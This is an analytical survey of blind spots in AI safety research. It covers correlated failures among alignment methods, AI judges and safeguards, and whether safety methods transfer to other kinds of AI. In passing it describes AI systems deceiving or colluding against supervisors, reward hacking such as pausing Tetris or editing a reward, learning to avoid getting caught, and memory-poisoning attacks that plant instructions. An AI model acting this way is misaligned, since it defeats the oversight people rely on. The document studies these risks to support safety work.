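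The best practical proposal from work mapping the field is that researchers should state in each paper which problems, artefacts and techniques it covers and which it excludes. They would also state whether they excluded each one because it does not apply or because the work can wait. An auditor could then tell a known gap from a combination of problem, artefact and technique that nobody had considered.

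### Counting agendas and co-authors

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual survey from Arb Research, avoids some of the trouble with keywords because people read and sorted the material. Its compilers organised about 800 links by research agenda, spending around two hours on each entry. They compared the agendas with a list of 13 problems that the researcher known as davidad published in 2023. Several of these problems concern "pivotal processes" (decisive measures to prevent an AI catastrophe). The table rewords the problems and gives the counts from Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025).

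| Problem | Agendas |
|---|---|
| Goals learned in training go wrong in new situations | 29 |
| A superintelligence can fool its human supervisors | 26 |
| Human values are hard to specify | 24 |
| A superintelligence can hack the software that supervises it | 13 |
| Very different goals lead to the same dangerous subgoals | 8 |
| A confined system might escape | 8 |
| Systems have reasons to resist correction | 6 |
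| Decisive measures should be fair | 4 |
| Humans cannot bargain with a superintelligence as equals | 3 |
| Humanlike minds are not necessarily safe | 3 |
| Someone else may deploy an unsafe superintelligence first | 3 |
| Decisive measures may need dangerous capabilities | 1 |
| Decisive measures may need plans too complex to understand | 0 |

The three most popular problems account for 79 of the 128 entries, or 62 per cent, but the low counts for other problems have explanations other than neglect. The review leaves out policy and strategy, which probably include most of the work on stopping someone else from deploying an unsafe system. Many researchers may not think in terms of decisive measures, and the compilers present the list as one view of the field. The problem with no agendas also overlaps with one that has 26, because a person who cannot understand a plan is easy to fool about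 it.

The numbers do not measure effort either, because an agenda with one researcher counts as much as an agenda with hundreds. According to Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Methodology*, each entry is the compilers' best guess about which problems an agenda would affect if it succeeded. The review also contains mistakes. A reader from the company AE Studio reported that the entry on its work, which was about neglected approaches, appeared to contain invented titles.

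Even a perfect count could find only known gaps, because davidad had already listed all 13 problems. The compilers admit that they mostly capture "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems that somebody could already write a paper about. This survey is most likely to miss paradigm-dependent blind spots, because they are hard to describe in the field's usual terms.

A neighbouring field may already have terms for what a safety agenda misses. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured how separate AI safety and AI ethics are. They describe safety researchers as studying matters such as robustness, deception and catastrophic risk, and ethics researchers as studying fairness, accountability and the harm that AI does today. Roytburg and Miller used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers from 102,329 at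 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They report that, among authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between researchers in the same field.

Roytburg and Miller also argue that a few well-connected people link the two camps. The best-connected 5 per cent of authors lie on 88.1 per cent of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers. (The abstract says 5 per cent of papers, but the results are about authors.) But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4 per cent. Nearly all of the effect therefore comes from the shape of the network, in which some people have many co-authors, rather than from the division between the camps. Removing the 200 best-connected authors cut the figure to 50.8 per cent, and to 47.5 per cent with shuffled labels, so the links between the camps do not look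 unusually fragile.

Co-authorship distance is a better sign of separation. Only 16.9 per cent of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher were linked by five or fewer steps of co-authorship, against 21.5 per cent when the field labels were shuffled. Even so, 51 per cent of researchers in the network matched keywords from both fields. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that people can read each other's work without writing papers together. Their study does not identify any problem that ethics researchers know about and safety researchers have missed. It is more useful for choosing whom to consult, such as an outsider to review a laboratory's list of assumptions.

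### Safety methods and the conditions that defeat them

Many developers now rely on defence in depth, which means using several protections so that one may hold if another fails. An accident then happens only when all the protections fail together. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examined how far AI safety methods share the same weaknesses. They compared seven methods with seven failure conditions, meaning circumstances in which a method has a non-negligible chance of failing.

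Three of the methods train a language model on feedback. With human feedback, people rate the model's answers and the model learns to give answers they rate highly. With AI feedback, another AI system replaces some or all of the human raters and judges answers by a written set of rules. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model in the hope that the model will become better than its supervisor.

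Researchers designed two other methods for supervising AI systems with more knowledge than people have. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a human judge picks the winner. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into easier parts for weaker AI systems, trains a stronger system on the combined results, and repeats the process. In representation engineering, researchers find patterns of activity inside a model that go with a concept such as honesty, and strengthen or weaken them.

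In the seventh method, Scientist AI, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a system that would explain what it observes and answer questions, but would not plan or act in pursuit of goals. They hope that a system with no goals of its own would have no reason to deceive anyone or seek power. One part of the system would form theories about the world, and the other would use them to answer questions and state how uncertain the answers are. In the long run, developers would train both parts from scratch to approximate Bayesian reasoning, which weighs each theory by its prior plausibility and its fit with the evidence. People could use the system to speed up safety research or to check an ordinary AI agent's actions before it takes them.

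The failure conditions include cost, which means developers will not accept a method's expense or the loss of performance. A method fails on capability if it stops working when AI becomes extremely able or improves in a sudden jump. Deception means models learn early in training to pretend they share human goals, and collusion means AI systems work together against the people who rely on one to check another. "Narrow training" refers to emergent misalignment, the finding that a model trained to write insecure code can start to misbehave in unrelated ways. Checking is a problem if judging an answer is not much easier than producing one. A model may also generalise badly from its safety training, for instance by behaving well only in situations that resemble that training.

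The next table gives Dung and Mai's verdicts. "Fails" means the condition could defeat the method, and "text" marks places where their written analysis differs from their own table.

| Method | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Narrow training | Checking | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Holds | Fails | Fails | Holds | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| AI feedback | Holds | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
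| Weak-to-strong | Holds | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Debate | Unclear | Fails | Holds | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Representation engineering | Holds | Holds | Fails | Holds | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| Scientist AI | Fails | Unclear (text: fails) | Holds | Unclear | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Iterated amplification | Fails | Holds | Holds (text: may fail) | Holds (text: may fail) | Holds | Holds | Fails |

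The main finding is that the three feedback methods share almost all their failure conditions. All three fail under the same five conditions, and two of them also fail under a sixth, collusion. Dung and Mai attribute this overlap to the standard training process that all three depend on. A laboratory that used all three would therefore have much less protection than it would get from three methods that fail independently.

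But representation engineering is also cheap according to their table, and it fails under only two conditions. (They call its cost moderate in their discussion but low in their analysis.) This suggests that the overlap comes from relying on feedback rather than from low cost, and that a laboratory with little to spend on safety could still choose methods that fail in different ways.

### When the table and the text disagree

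In their table, Dung and Mai list only cost and generalisation as problems that would defeat iterated amplification. But in the text they write that the AI systems working on different parts of a task may be prone to deception and collusion, because the method could still produce superhuman systems. They later add that early deception may threaten every method except debate and Scientist AI, which also contradicts the table. The discrepancy remains in their 2026 conference version.

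The difference between the table and the text matters because the paper recommends Scientist AI and iterated amplification as the methods with the fewest failure conditions. Iterated amplification has two in the table, the same as representation engineering, but four in the text, close to the five for human feedback. Scientist AI has one in the table, plus two that are unclear, capability and collusion. The text counts capability as a failure condition because a very capable system might develop its own goals, and even a superintelligent chatbot without goals could manipulate people or help someone misuse it. That gives Scientist AI two, the same as representation engineering, with collusion still unclear.

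So the text does not support the ranking. Dung and Mai's other main recommendation, to combine debate with representation engineering, is better supported, since generalisation is the only condition that clearly makes both fail. But they note that nobody yet knows whether debate works in practice, and its good rating on deception depends on mathematical results that use idealised assumptions.

Counting conditions is a crude way to rank methods because some conditions are much more likely than others. For example, Scientist AI's resistance to deception won't protect anyone if no company will pay for the system. Whether a condition applies to a method can also depend on the version of the method. Iterated amplification, as Dung and Mai understand it, avoids the narrow-training problem because the system learns without first being trained on large amounts of text. Starting from an ordinary language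 model to save money would presumably bring the problem back.

Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory and say their lists are not exhaustive. For example, they leave out monitoring and evaluation, which developers would normally use alongside these methods. Their table is still useful when read alongside the Shallow Review, which lists two outputs on Scientist AI and six on debate for the year to November 2025, but 57 on attacking current models to see what they do. The review includes only selected links, so these counts are a rough measure of effort, but much less work seems to go into some of the methods that fail differently.

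### What a shared condition does to the odds

In an example from Dung and Mai, ten methods each fail with probability 0.1, and an accident happens only if all ten fail. The chance of an accident is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but one in ten if the methods always fail together. Real methods fall between these extremes.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a laboratory has two methods that each fail with probability 0.1. If the failures are independent, both methods fail with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Now suppose that half of each method's risk comes from a shared failure condition, such as early deception, which has a probability of 0.05 and always defeats both. When the condition is absent, the methods fail independently, each with probability 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053, so that each method's total risk is still 0.1. The chance that both fail is then 0.05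 + 0.95 × 0.053², or about 0.053, which is roughly five times what the laboratory would calculate if it assumed all failures were independent.

A third method of the same kind lowers the chance that all the methods fail from 0.053 to about 0.0501. Adding more such methods cannot lower it below 0.05, because the shared condition makes them all fail. If the laboratory instead added a worse method that failed three times in ten, but independently of the other two, the chance that all three failed would be 0.053 × 0.3, or about 0.016. This is the basic argument for funding methods that fail for different reasons, even if each is less reliable.

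The same calculation can be done with correlations. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, use a standard formula for two safeguards that face the same input. If they fail with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their failures, both fail with probability p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)). In the example above, ρ is about 0.47, so a correlation well below 1 can greatly increase the chance that both fail. Alotaibi and Ahmed also point out that a second safeguard helps whenever it blocks something that the first lets through. The second method in the example is therefore still worth having, because it cuts the risk from 0.1 to 0.053.

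### Measuring shared failures

Dung and Mai's verdicts are judgements, and for some methods there is little to measure. For example, they know of no state-of-the-art system trained by debate or iterated amplification. However, several studies from 2026 have measured whether AI judges make the same mistakes, which tests an assumption behind AI feedback and other forms of AI-assisted oversight.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine AI judges from seven model families on 1,000 examples that required classifying how two statements were related. The study estimates the number of independent judges a panel is equivalent to as k/(1 + (k − 1)r), where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. The nine judges were equivalent to about two independent ones, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.44. The panel did not do meaningfully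 better than its best single member on any dataset.

The figure applies only to those judges and examples, but *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for ten other judges, which were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones. Using different model families, prompts or training runs did not eliminate the shared errors. These errors could mislead a developer about whether a result is statistically significant. In one of the study's comparisons of preferred and rejected answers, ten judges cast 1,000 votes on 100 pairs. Treating every vote as independent gives a test statistic of 2.03, just above the usual significance threshold of 1.96, but treating each pair as one observation gives 1.52.

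Asking the judges to check one another does not solve the problem. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) shows that, without further assumptions, nobody can use the judges' scores alone to identify an error they all share. If every judge gives a bad answer a high score, the scores look the same as they would for a good answer, so somebody has to check a sample of the answers by other means.

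The results for safeguards are harder to interpret. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on two older open models, and also ran the same test twice without any safeguard. The agreement between those two runs was enough to explain how often each pair of safeguards failed together. Some requests get past any protection more easily than others, so safeguards can fail on the same requests without sharing a weakness. The judges might similarly agree on a wrong answer because the question was ambiguous.

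Software engineers faced a similar problem when they tried to make programs reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and letting the versions vote. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts that John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this idea in 1986 with 27 programmers at two universities who worked without communicating, and found that the programs did not fail independently. Later work on human programmers found that using several versions could still make a system more reliable, even when their failures were not independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports that Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the 1986 experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages, and again found substantial common failures.

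None of these studies tested whether safety methods fail together against a model that is trying to deceive people. But they do show a gap in Dung and Mai's table. It has a column for collusion, in which AI systems work together against their supervisors, but no column for judges that make the same mistake without colluding, which would undermine AI feedback just as effectively.

### Rows and columns that nobody wrote down

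A table can reveal a gap only where it already has a row and a column. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues used 22 groups of problems, none of them specifically for deception during training or for collusion, which are both columns in Dung and Mai's table. A reader could have filled in every cell of their 2020 map without considering either problem, although the row for swarms might have made someone think of collusion. Emergent misalignment became a column only after an experiment revealed it in 2025.

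Several tables can share an omission if their makers read the same things. Software has a similar problem, where programmers who never speak to each other can all leave something out because it is missing from the specification. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues took their safety terms from the field's own surveys and blogs, and Dung and Mai drew their failure conditions from the literature on the methods. Comparing independently made tables might give some idea of how many items they all miss, but these tables are not very independent.

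The 2019 survey by Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suggests a better way to add unfamiliar kinds of AI system to a map of the field. They listed properties that a system might have and considered the possible combinations, whether or not anyone was building such a system. For example, a system may or may not receive inputs, and may or may not produce outputs, which gives four kinds. They point out that even the kind with neither could be harmful, because a sealed simulation of artificial life might evolve something that eventually broke out, or might simulate suffering. They chose the properties themselves and do not claim that their list is complete.

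This approach also led them to a more specific omission than any of the empty cells in their later map. They noted that most safety research on reinforcement learning assumes that a system and its environment take turns, as in chess. Animals, and probably future robots, face a world in which either side can act at any moment, which may make safety problems more complex. A researcher could have started work on that in 2019. Robotics engineers probably already knew that the turn-taking assumption doesn't fit robots, since a robot's surroundings keep changing while it works out what to do.

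## Would current safety methods carry over to a different kind of AI?

In a scenario test, an auditor considers a few plausible alternatives to today's large language models. For each one, she judges whether current safety methods would work unchanged, work after adaptation, or fail. She then asks what new problems the alternative would bring. Judging current methods shows how much of a research portfolio depends on one kind of AI, but only looking for new problems can reveal a blind spot.

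The answers depend on what counts as a language model. One useful definition is a system trained first on a huge body of data that includes text, then adjusted by developers using examples or rewards. This definition includes models that also process images. Alternatives to language models include systems that gain most of their ability by adding to a store of memories, hybrids that do much of their reasoning with explicit symbols, systems that learn to pursue goals before learning much about the world, and groups of agents far more capable than any of their members.

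Arguments that current safety methods would carry over usually assume that the new system is not wildly superhuman and that developers can train it to do specific things. If both are true, much safety research would transfer directly. Developers can test how a system behaves without knowing how it works. Researchers who train hidden goals into language models to test whether auditors can find them could repeat the experiment on another kind of AI. Some interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, breaks the model's activity into parts, only a few of which are active at once. This may also work on other kinds of AI, because any general system needs only a little of its knowledge for each task. The clearest failure is chain-of-thought monitoring, which checks the reasoning a model writes out before answering and so wouldn't work on a system that doesn't reason in words.

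Current safety research can also help indirectly. A trustworthy language model could monitor a different kind of AI or help people build it safely, even if no existing safety method worked on the new system.

The main difficulty is that the new system may generalise differently from language models. A questionnaire that reliably detects flattery in language models might be easy to run on the new system but predict nothing about its behaviour.

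### Systems that keep learning after release

The nearest alternative is a language model that keeps changing while people use it, which would undermine testing a model only once, before release. Part of this shift has already happened. *DriftGuard* (2026) describes persistent memory as a standard component of the language-model agents that companies deploy.

If the weights change too, safety training can wear off. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) notes that further training, even on harmless data, can make a model less safe by disturbing the weights that safe behaviour depends on. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) sets a stricter goal than ordinary continual learning, which tries to add new skills without losing old ones. The model must also stay inside a "safety basin", a range of weights for which it behaves safely, throughout training and not just at the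 end. This is the right standard for a system that has no final version. Its method selects training examples by their gradients, which indicate how strongly each example would change the weights. In one experiment, a model trained on examples with moderate gradients kept a basin about as wide as the original model's. Safety training might therefore carry over if adapted, but it would have to continue for as long as the system learned.

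*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that an agent loses information each time it summarises its notes, so its record of a user's preferences can become stronger or weaker than the preferences themselves. For example, "prefers trains" might become "refuses to fly". The paper proposes measuring this drift by comparing the current memory with a trusted record, which someone has to maintain.

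*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) warns that an agent may drift over hundreds or thousands of interactions without a detectable anomaly in any single one. It cites simulations by Lam and colleagues in which behaviour had changed significantly after about 1,000 interactions, but treats that number only as an order of magnitude.

Suppose each interaction moves some measure of the agent's behaviour up or down at random by about one unit. A monitor that checks for jumps of more than five units will almost never raise an alarm. But the typical distance from the starting point grows with the square root of the number of interactions, so after 1,000 interactions the agent will typically be about √1,000, or 32, units from where it started. A monitor could detect this drift by comparing the agent's current behaviour with that of the version the developer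 released, instead of with its behaviour a moment earlier.

Memory also gives attackers a new target. *DriftGuard* cites attacks that plant a false memory through a single tool use or a web page the agent reads, and others that hide instructions that take effect only in a later session. A monitor that examines only the session in which the harm occurs would miss the cause. A scenario test should find this kind of problem, but this example isn't evidence that the test works, because researchers demonstrated these attacks on working agents.

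### Brain-like AI

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects a much larger change. *Foom & Doom 2*, published in June 2025, argues that the most powerful future systems will use the same algorithmic tricks as the human brain, though they won't be copies of anyone's brain. Byrnes has in mind a form of reinforcement learning in which a system learns how the world works, imagines plans, and uses a learned "critic" to judge how good their results would be. Rewards then correct the critic. He thinks MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, is closer to this than a language model is, but that nobody has yet invented the powerful version.

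Byrnes's argument depends on where a system's abilities come from. A language model learns to predict what people write and then writes similar things, so he attributes about 99 per cent of its competence to imitation. In his partly made-up example, a model's chance of producing a difficult proof is 10⁻⁵⁰ before training, 0.1 per cent after learning from text, 1 per cent after training on feedback, and 30 per cent after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The total increase is about 164 doublings, of which learning from text contributes about 156, or 95 per cent. That roughly fits his claim, but the later stages still make success 300 times more likely, and developers may rely on them more in future. Byrnes accepts that his rule of thumb could then stop being true.

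If Byrnes is right, training on human feedback works because it selects among habits the model picked up from people, many of which are decent. A brain-like system would have no such habits, so rewards would have to create its motives from nothing. He thinks that a reward based on visible behaviour cannot distinguish "don't do bad things" from "don't get caught", and that the system would learn the second.

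He also expects amplified oversight to fail, partly because developers would need a trustworthy weaker system to start with, and he does not know how to make one. The overseer would also have to learn the same new ideas as the system it was checking, and learning them might change the overseer's motives. Spot checks would become much less useful too. If a system has spent six months working out a strategy for a new company, an overseer cannot judge one decision without knowing most of what the system has learned since it began.

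The last objection may apply well before anyone builds a brain-like AI. A language-model agent that works on a project for months and keeps a large store of notes puts its overseer in much the same position. The scenario test therefore suggests an experiment on current systems. Researchers could give judges the same decisions with and without the project's history and compare how many planted errors they find.

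Brain-like AI would also bring back a problem that worried researchers in the 2010s, in which a system obtains a reward without doing what its designer wanted. One program, for instance, paused a game of Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing. Byrnes thinks people now take this problem less seriously because language models usually interpret requests sensibly, and that it will return with systems whose rewards are written in code. The 2016 cleaning robot had the same problem when it switched off its own vision. An auditor could therefore look for candidate problems in older agendas written with other systems in mind.

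Another problem, goals that go wrong in new situations, might shrink. The Shallow Review found more agendas on this problem than on any other in its list. Byrnes argues that a system that keeps receiving rewards will usually correct such an error soon after acting on it. That is too late if the action is irreversible, as when a system edits its own reward. The system also won't correct the error if it deliberately avoids the experience that would change it, as a person might refuse an addictive drug. These exceptions include some of the most dangerous cases, but they are narrower than the problem most agendas describe.

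Byrnes returned to the subject in February 2026 with *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence). He argues that either language models will remain imitators and some other kind of AI will reach superintelligence, or developers will change language models so much that imitation no longer keeps them decent. In both cases the system would get its power from searching for actions that achieve its goals, and Byrnes expects it to be ruthless unless somebody discovers how to prevent that.

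One commenter on the post thought it more than 50 per cent likely that developers could preserve a language model's good character as it kept learning if they also kept training it for that character. Byrnes replied that such training works because, in human writing, people who promise to be honest usually go on to be honest. The further a model moves from what it learned from that writing, the less reason there is to expect the training to work.

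Another commenter asked why imitation and goal-directed search were the only ways to achieve impressive things. Byrnes answered that conventional programming was a third way but would not lead to superintelligence. He added that if there were another promising approach, he would probably have heard of it. This argument by elimination has the weakness that Stanford described in scientific reasoning.

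### World-model systems

Yann LeCun also thinks that language models are the wrong route to human-level AI, but he is much more hopeful about the safety of what will replace them. He left Meta to found a company called AMI, according to *From language models to world models*, an article by CNIL, the French data protection authority. In *World Models*, a lecture at Brown University, LeCun (2026) describes systems that learn to predict the consequences of actions. They predict an abstract summary of what will happen rather than every detail, such as every pixel of a video.

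LeCun argues that text contains too little information about the world. He estimates that a language model learns from about 9 × 10¹³ bytes of text, while a child takes in about 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes by age four. Much of what a child sees is repetitive, so the byte counts don't measure useful information. He also points out that a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice.

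In LeCun's design, the system searches for a sequence of actions that will accomplish a task at low cost. In simplified form, it chooses the actions that minimise

C(s_T) + G(s₁) + G(s₂) + … + G(s_T),

where s₁ to s_T are the states that the system predicts after each action, C measures how far the last one is from completing the task, and G is a penalty for breaking a safety rule, or guardrail. The guardrails affect every plan, whereas jailbreaks can get around a language model's safety training. LeCun (2024) summarises the aim as systems that are safe "By design, not by fine-tuning."

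But the guardrails apply to predicted states, so they can fail when the predictions are wrong. A household robot with a severe penalty for hitting people can still hit a child behind a sofa if its model does not predict that a child might be there. Searching through more plans can make this worse. If the model wrongly rates one plan in 1,000 as safe, a planner that compares 10,000 plans will find about ten such plans, and may choose one because dangerous shortcuts are often quick. Safety researchers would have to study how a planner exploits errors in its own model.

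Someone also has to write the guardrails, and Byrnes counts model-based planning among the methods that turn innocent objectives into ruthless ones. For example, a system given the objective of making a person happy might drug them, since that would satisfy the objective as written. LeCun and Byrnes expect fairly similar kinds of system, but they disagree mainly about whether anyone knows how to write objectives that would make such a system safe.

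Many current tests would need rebuilding. Behavioural testing can apply to many kinds of AI, but tests made of written questions are useless for a robot that neither reads nor writes. Chain-of-thought monitoring would fail too, but developers could instead inspect the system's predictions of the future, which it makes before acting. If researchers could translate those abstract predictions into words or pictures, they might learn more about the system's plans than they now learn about a language model's.

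### Large groups of agents

The fourth alternative could consist entirely of language models. A large group of agents that divide up work, share notes and check one another might do things that no single agent could, much as a company can build an aircraft even though no employee knows how to build a whole one.

*Agent Drift* (2026) argues that the behaviour of a group of AI agents that share a memory can deteriorate over time even if no agent's weights change. Each agent responds to what it and the others have already written, so a small change can feed back through the shared memory and grow. The group could therefore begin to behave badly even if every member's safety training remained intact. The paper points out that this matters for safety strategies that focus more on training than on managing systems in use.

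Testing each agent in a group separately would not be enough. If each of 1,000 agents has a 0.1 per cent chance of starting some harmful behaviour on a given day, independently of the others, the chance that at least one will start it is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. The outcome then depends on whether the others ignore it, report it or join in. Hundreds of agents joined in during an incident in July 2026. Testing every pair would take 499,500 tests, and a pair might still behave differently from a crowd.

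A bad idea can also persist in a group of agents after somebody has corrected the agent that started it, because the other agents have copied it into their notes and may pass it back. A developer would need a record of where each note came from, so that they could remove a note along with everything based on it.

### What would carry over

The table gives a rough judgement for six common methods. The two verdicts marked with an asterisk rest mainly on Byrnes's arguments.

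| Method | Keeps learning | Brain-like | World model | Group of agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of behaviour | Repeat during use | Repeat, and trust good results less | Rebuild if it doesn't use text | Test the whole group |
| Training on human feedback | Renew as the system learns | Fails* | Could help to set guardrails | Works on members only |
| Reading written reasoning | Read its memory too | Fails | Fails | Read messages too |
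| Interpretability | Repeat after changes | Adapt to new design | Translate its predictions | Misses patterns across agents |
| Amplified oversight | Give the overseer the history | Fails* | Unclear | Weak if overseers join in |
| Monitoring and limits on access | Compare with released version | Mostly works | Mostly works, but physical harm can be fast | Cover shared channels |

Monitoring and limits on access carry over best because they depend mainly on the AI being a program on a computer that somebody controls, and much less on how it learned. Methods that depend most on imitation or written language carry over worst. A column for Scientist AI, the proposed system without goals of its own, would differ from the other columns.

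Most of the entries amount to "needs adapting", which is a weakness of the test. Almost any method will carry over if people may change it enough, and its inventors have an incentive to call a complete rebuild an adaptation. An auditor should write down what would have to change, how much work that would take and what result would show that the adapted method had failed.

The test raised specific problems, such as overseers who lack an agent's history and planners that exploit errors in their own models. Specialists in each kind of system already knew about most of these problems, so the test's main benefit here is to bring their knowledge to the people who write safety agendas.

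### Will language models remain the basis?

A laboratory could reasonably ignore the more distant alternatives if it were confident that language models would lead to human-level AI. *Big Picture AI Safety*, from the research organisation FAR AI, reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts, held between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven expected the first human-level AI to be fairly similar to the language models of the time, with better design and training and extra software to help it act, while four expected something quite different.

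Two of the seven thought that researchers should concentrate on language models, however likely other kinds of AI are, because people can study language models now. They compared this to watching for a truck heading towards you even though heart disease is statistically more likely to kill you. This is a good reason to do most of the experiments on language models, but a weaker reason to ignore the alternatives, since a scenario test takes little effort and people can address a risk before it becomes urgent.

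Daniel Filan, one of the interviewees, noted that many people had once expected the first general AI to resemble AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, because that was the recent breakthrough. He suspected that they were now making the same mistake with language models. Adam Gleave worried that developers might run out of training data. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, by contrast, argued that deep learning had produced all the breakthroughs since 2010 and would probably keep doing so. But this argument doesn't favor language models over the brain-like and world-model systems, which would probably be neural networks too.

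In these interviews, which are now old, Richard Ngo said that models could solve a five-minute puzzle but were nowhere near writing a mathematics textbook. In May 2026, METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, estimated that the strongest model it had tested could complete tasks that take a skilled human 16 hours at least half the time. This makes the case for language models stronger than it was in 2023, but it does not show that they can learn for years without human data, which Byrnes doubts.

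The sample was also small and unrepresentative. Six of the 17 people fell into neither camp, and none were from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers are unusually pessimistic about current methods. In a broader survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in 2025, about three quarters of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce general AI. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because someone could expect scaling alone to fail and still think that an improved language model would succeed.

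Developers could add new components to language models and gradually remove old ones, until people disagreed about whether the result was still a language model. This is another reason to state which features each safety method assumes, such as written reasoning or fixed weights.

### Choosing research without knowing the future

A funder still has to divide money between research that works only on language models and research that might work on other systems. In 2003, Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND set out a method for such choices called robust decision making. Analysts simulate how each plan performs in many possible futures and look for the conditions in which it does badly. They then look for plans that do acceptably well in most futures, even if they are not the best in any.

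One common measure is regret, the difference between a plan's result and the best result available in the same future. The next table gives invented scores for three research options, with regret in brackets.

| Research option | Language models remain | Hybrids take over | Brain-like AI takes over | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific to language models | 9 (0) | 3 (2) | 0 (4) | 4 |
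| Needs only observed behaviour | 6 (3) | 5 (0) | 4 (0) | 3 |
| General theory | 3 (6) | 3 (2) | 3 (1) | 6 |

Research that needs only observed behaviour has the smallest maximum regret, so a funder who wanted to limit regret in the worst case would choose it. A funder with a view about how likely each future is might choose differently. Let p be the probability that language models remain, with the rest divided equally between the other futures. The expected score is 9p + 3(1 − p)/2, or 1.5 + 7.5p, for the first option and 6p + 9(1 − p)/2, or 4.5 + 1.5p, for the second. The first is higher only if p is above 0.5. The interviews cannot settle whether it is, because seven of the eleven people leaning one way does not make the probability 64 per cent.

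A funder can also divide the money. If results are proportional to spending, splitting it equally between the first two options would score 7.5, 4 and 2 in the three futures. The largest regret would be 2, lower than for any single option.

A plan is robust only to the futures on the list used to choose it. With the three original futures, general theory looks like a poor choice because the second option beats it in all of them. If we add a fourth future, in which AI systems behave well whenever people are watching, and the three options score 0, 1 and 8 in it, their largest regrets become 8, 7 and 6, and theory now has the smallest.

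### What experiments on scenarios have measured

Business strategy researcher Paul Schoemaker reported in 1993 that people in his experiments generally gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after working with several scenarios. This is often an improvement, since people's ranges tend to be too narrow. But a planner can become less sure about the price of oil without thinking of anything new that might affect it.

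Shardul Phadnis, Chris Caplice, Yossi Sheffi and Mahender Singh got a different result in 2015 from field experiments with experts on long-range transport investments. Using several scenarios did not change the experts' confidence overall. They thought better or worse of an investment depending on how useful it looked in the scenario they had considered, and after several scenarios they tended to prefer more flexible investments. This is encouraging for using the scenario test to choose research, because methods that work on several kinds of AI are comparable to flexible investments.

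Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, found that imagining detailed scenarios can distort experts' probability estimates. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he describes exercises in which experts imagined in detail how a country's future might unfold. This made many outcomes seem more likely, so much so that the probabilities experts gave to mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100 per cent. Open-minded experts, who were usually the better forecasters, were especially prone to this.

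The same effect could change a funder's decision. Suppose she gives the three futures in the regret table probabilities of 60, 20 and 20 per cent, and so prefers research specific to language models. After reading vivid accounts of hybrids and brain-like AI, she raises each of those to 40 per cent but leaves language models at 60, for a total of 140 per cent. When she scales the numbers down to 100, language models fall to 43 per cent and she prefers the second option, although she has no new evidence. She can guard against this by recording her probabilities before she reads the scenarios and changing them only for a reason she can state.

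None of these experiments measured how many omissions people found with the help of scenarios. Schoemaker asked about quantities, Phadnis and his colleagues about investments, and Tetlock about political outcomes. In each case, the researchers chose in advance what the participants would judge.

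## Do premortems reveal problems that planners had missed?

Unlike the participants in those scenario experiments, people in a premortem have to come up with the problems themselves, so a premortem is a more direct way to look for omissions. A team can finish one in half a day. The experiment that many users take as proof that premortems work measured something other than whether they work.

### Klein's procedure

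The method comes from Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies how experienced people make decisions. As Klein (2007) explains in *Performing a Project Premortem*, the team first hears a briefing on the plan, and the leader then announces that the project has failed spectacularly. For a few minutes everyone works alone, writing down every reason for the failure they can think of, especially those they would normally be too tactful to mention. They then take turns reading out one reason each, starting with the project manager, until the team has recorded them all. The manager then reviews the list for ways to strengthen the plan.

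Contractors at American nuclear sites, who belong to the Energy Facility Contractors Group (EFCOG), use a stricter version. EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* (2017) forbids talking while people are writing, so the most vocal members can't set the direction. The facilitator describes a failure so bad that former teammates avoid each other's eyes in the street. The team can also include a "wild card", an experienced person with no direct connection to the project.

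A premortem might work for two reasons. First, it treats failure as certain, so participants have to find a cause. If they were asked only what might go wrong, they could answer "not much". Second, it makes doubt acceptable, because criticism is the task. In other settings, a person who criticises the boss's plan may seem disloyal. *Joy Leads to Overconfidence, and a Simple Countermeasure* likewise attributes any benefit to freeing people's imagination and making their doubts legitimate.

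McDermott (2023) saw Klein demonstrate the second mechanism in a class Klein taught in 2022. Klein gave the participants time to read the workshop agenda and asked for comments, but nobody spoke. McDermott had noticed some oddities in the order of events but didn't mention them.

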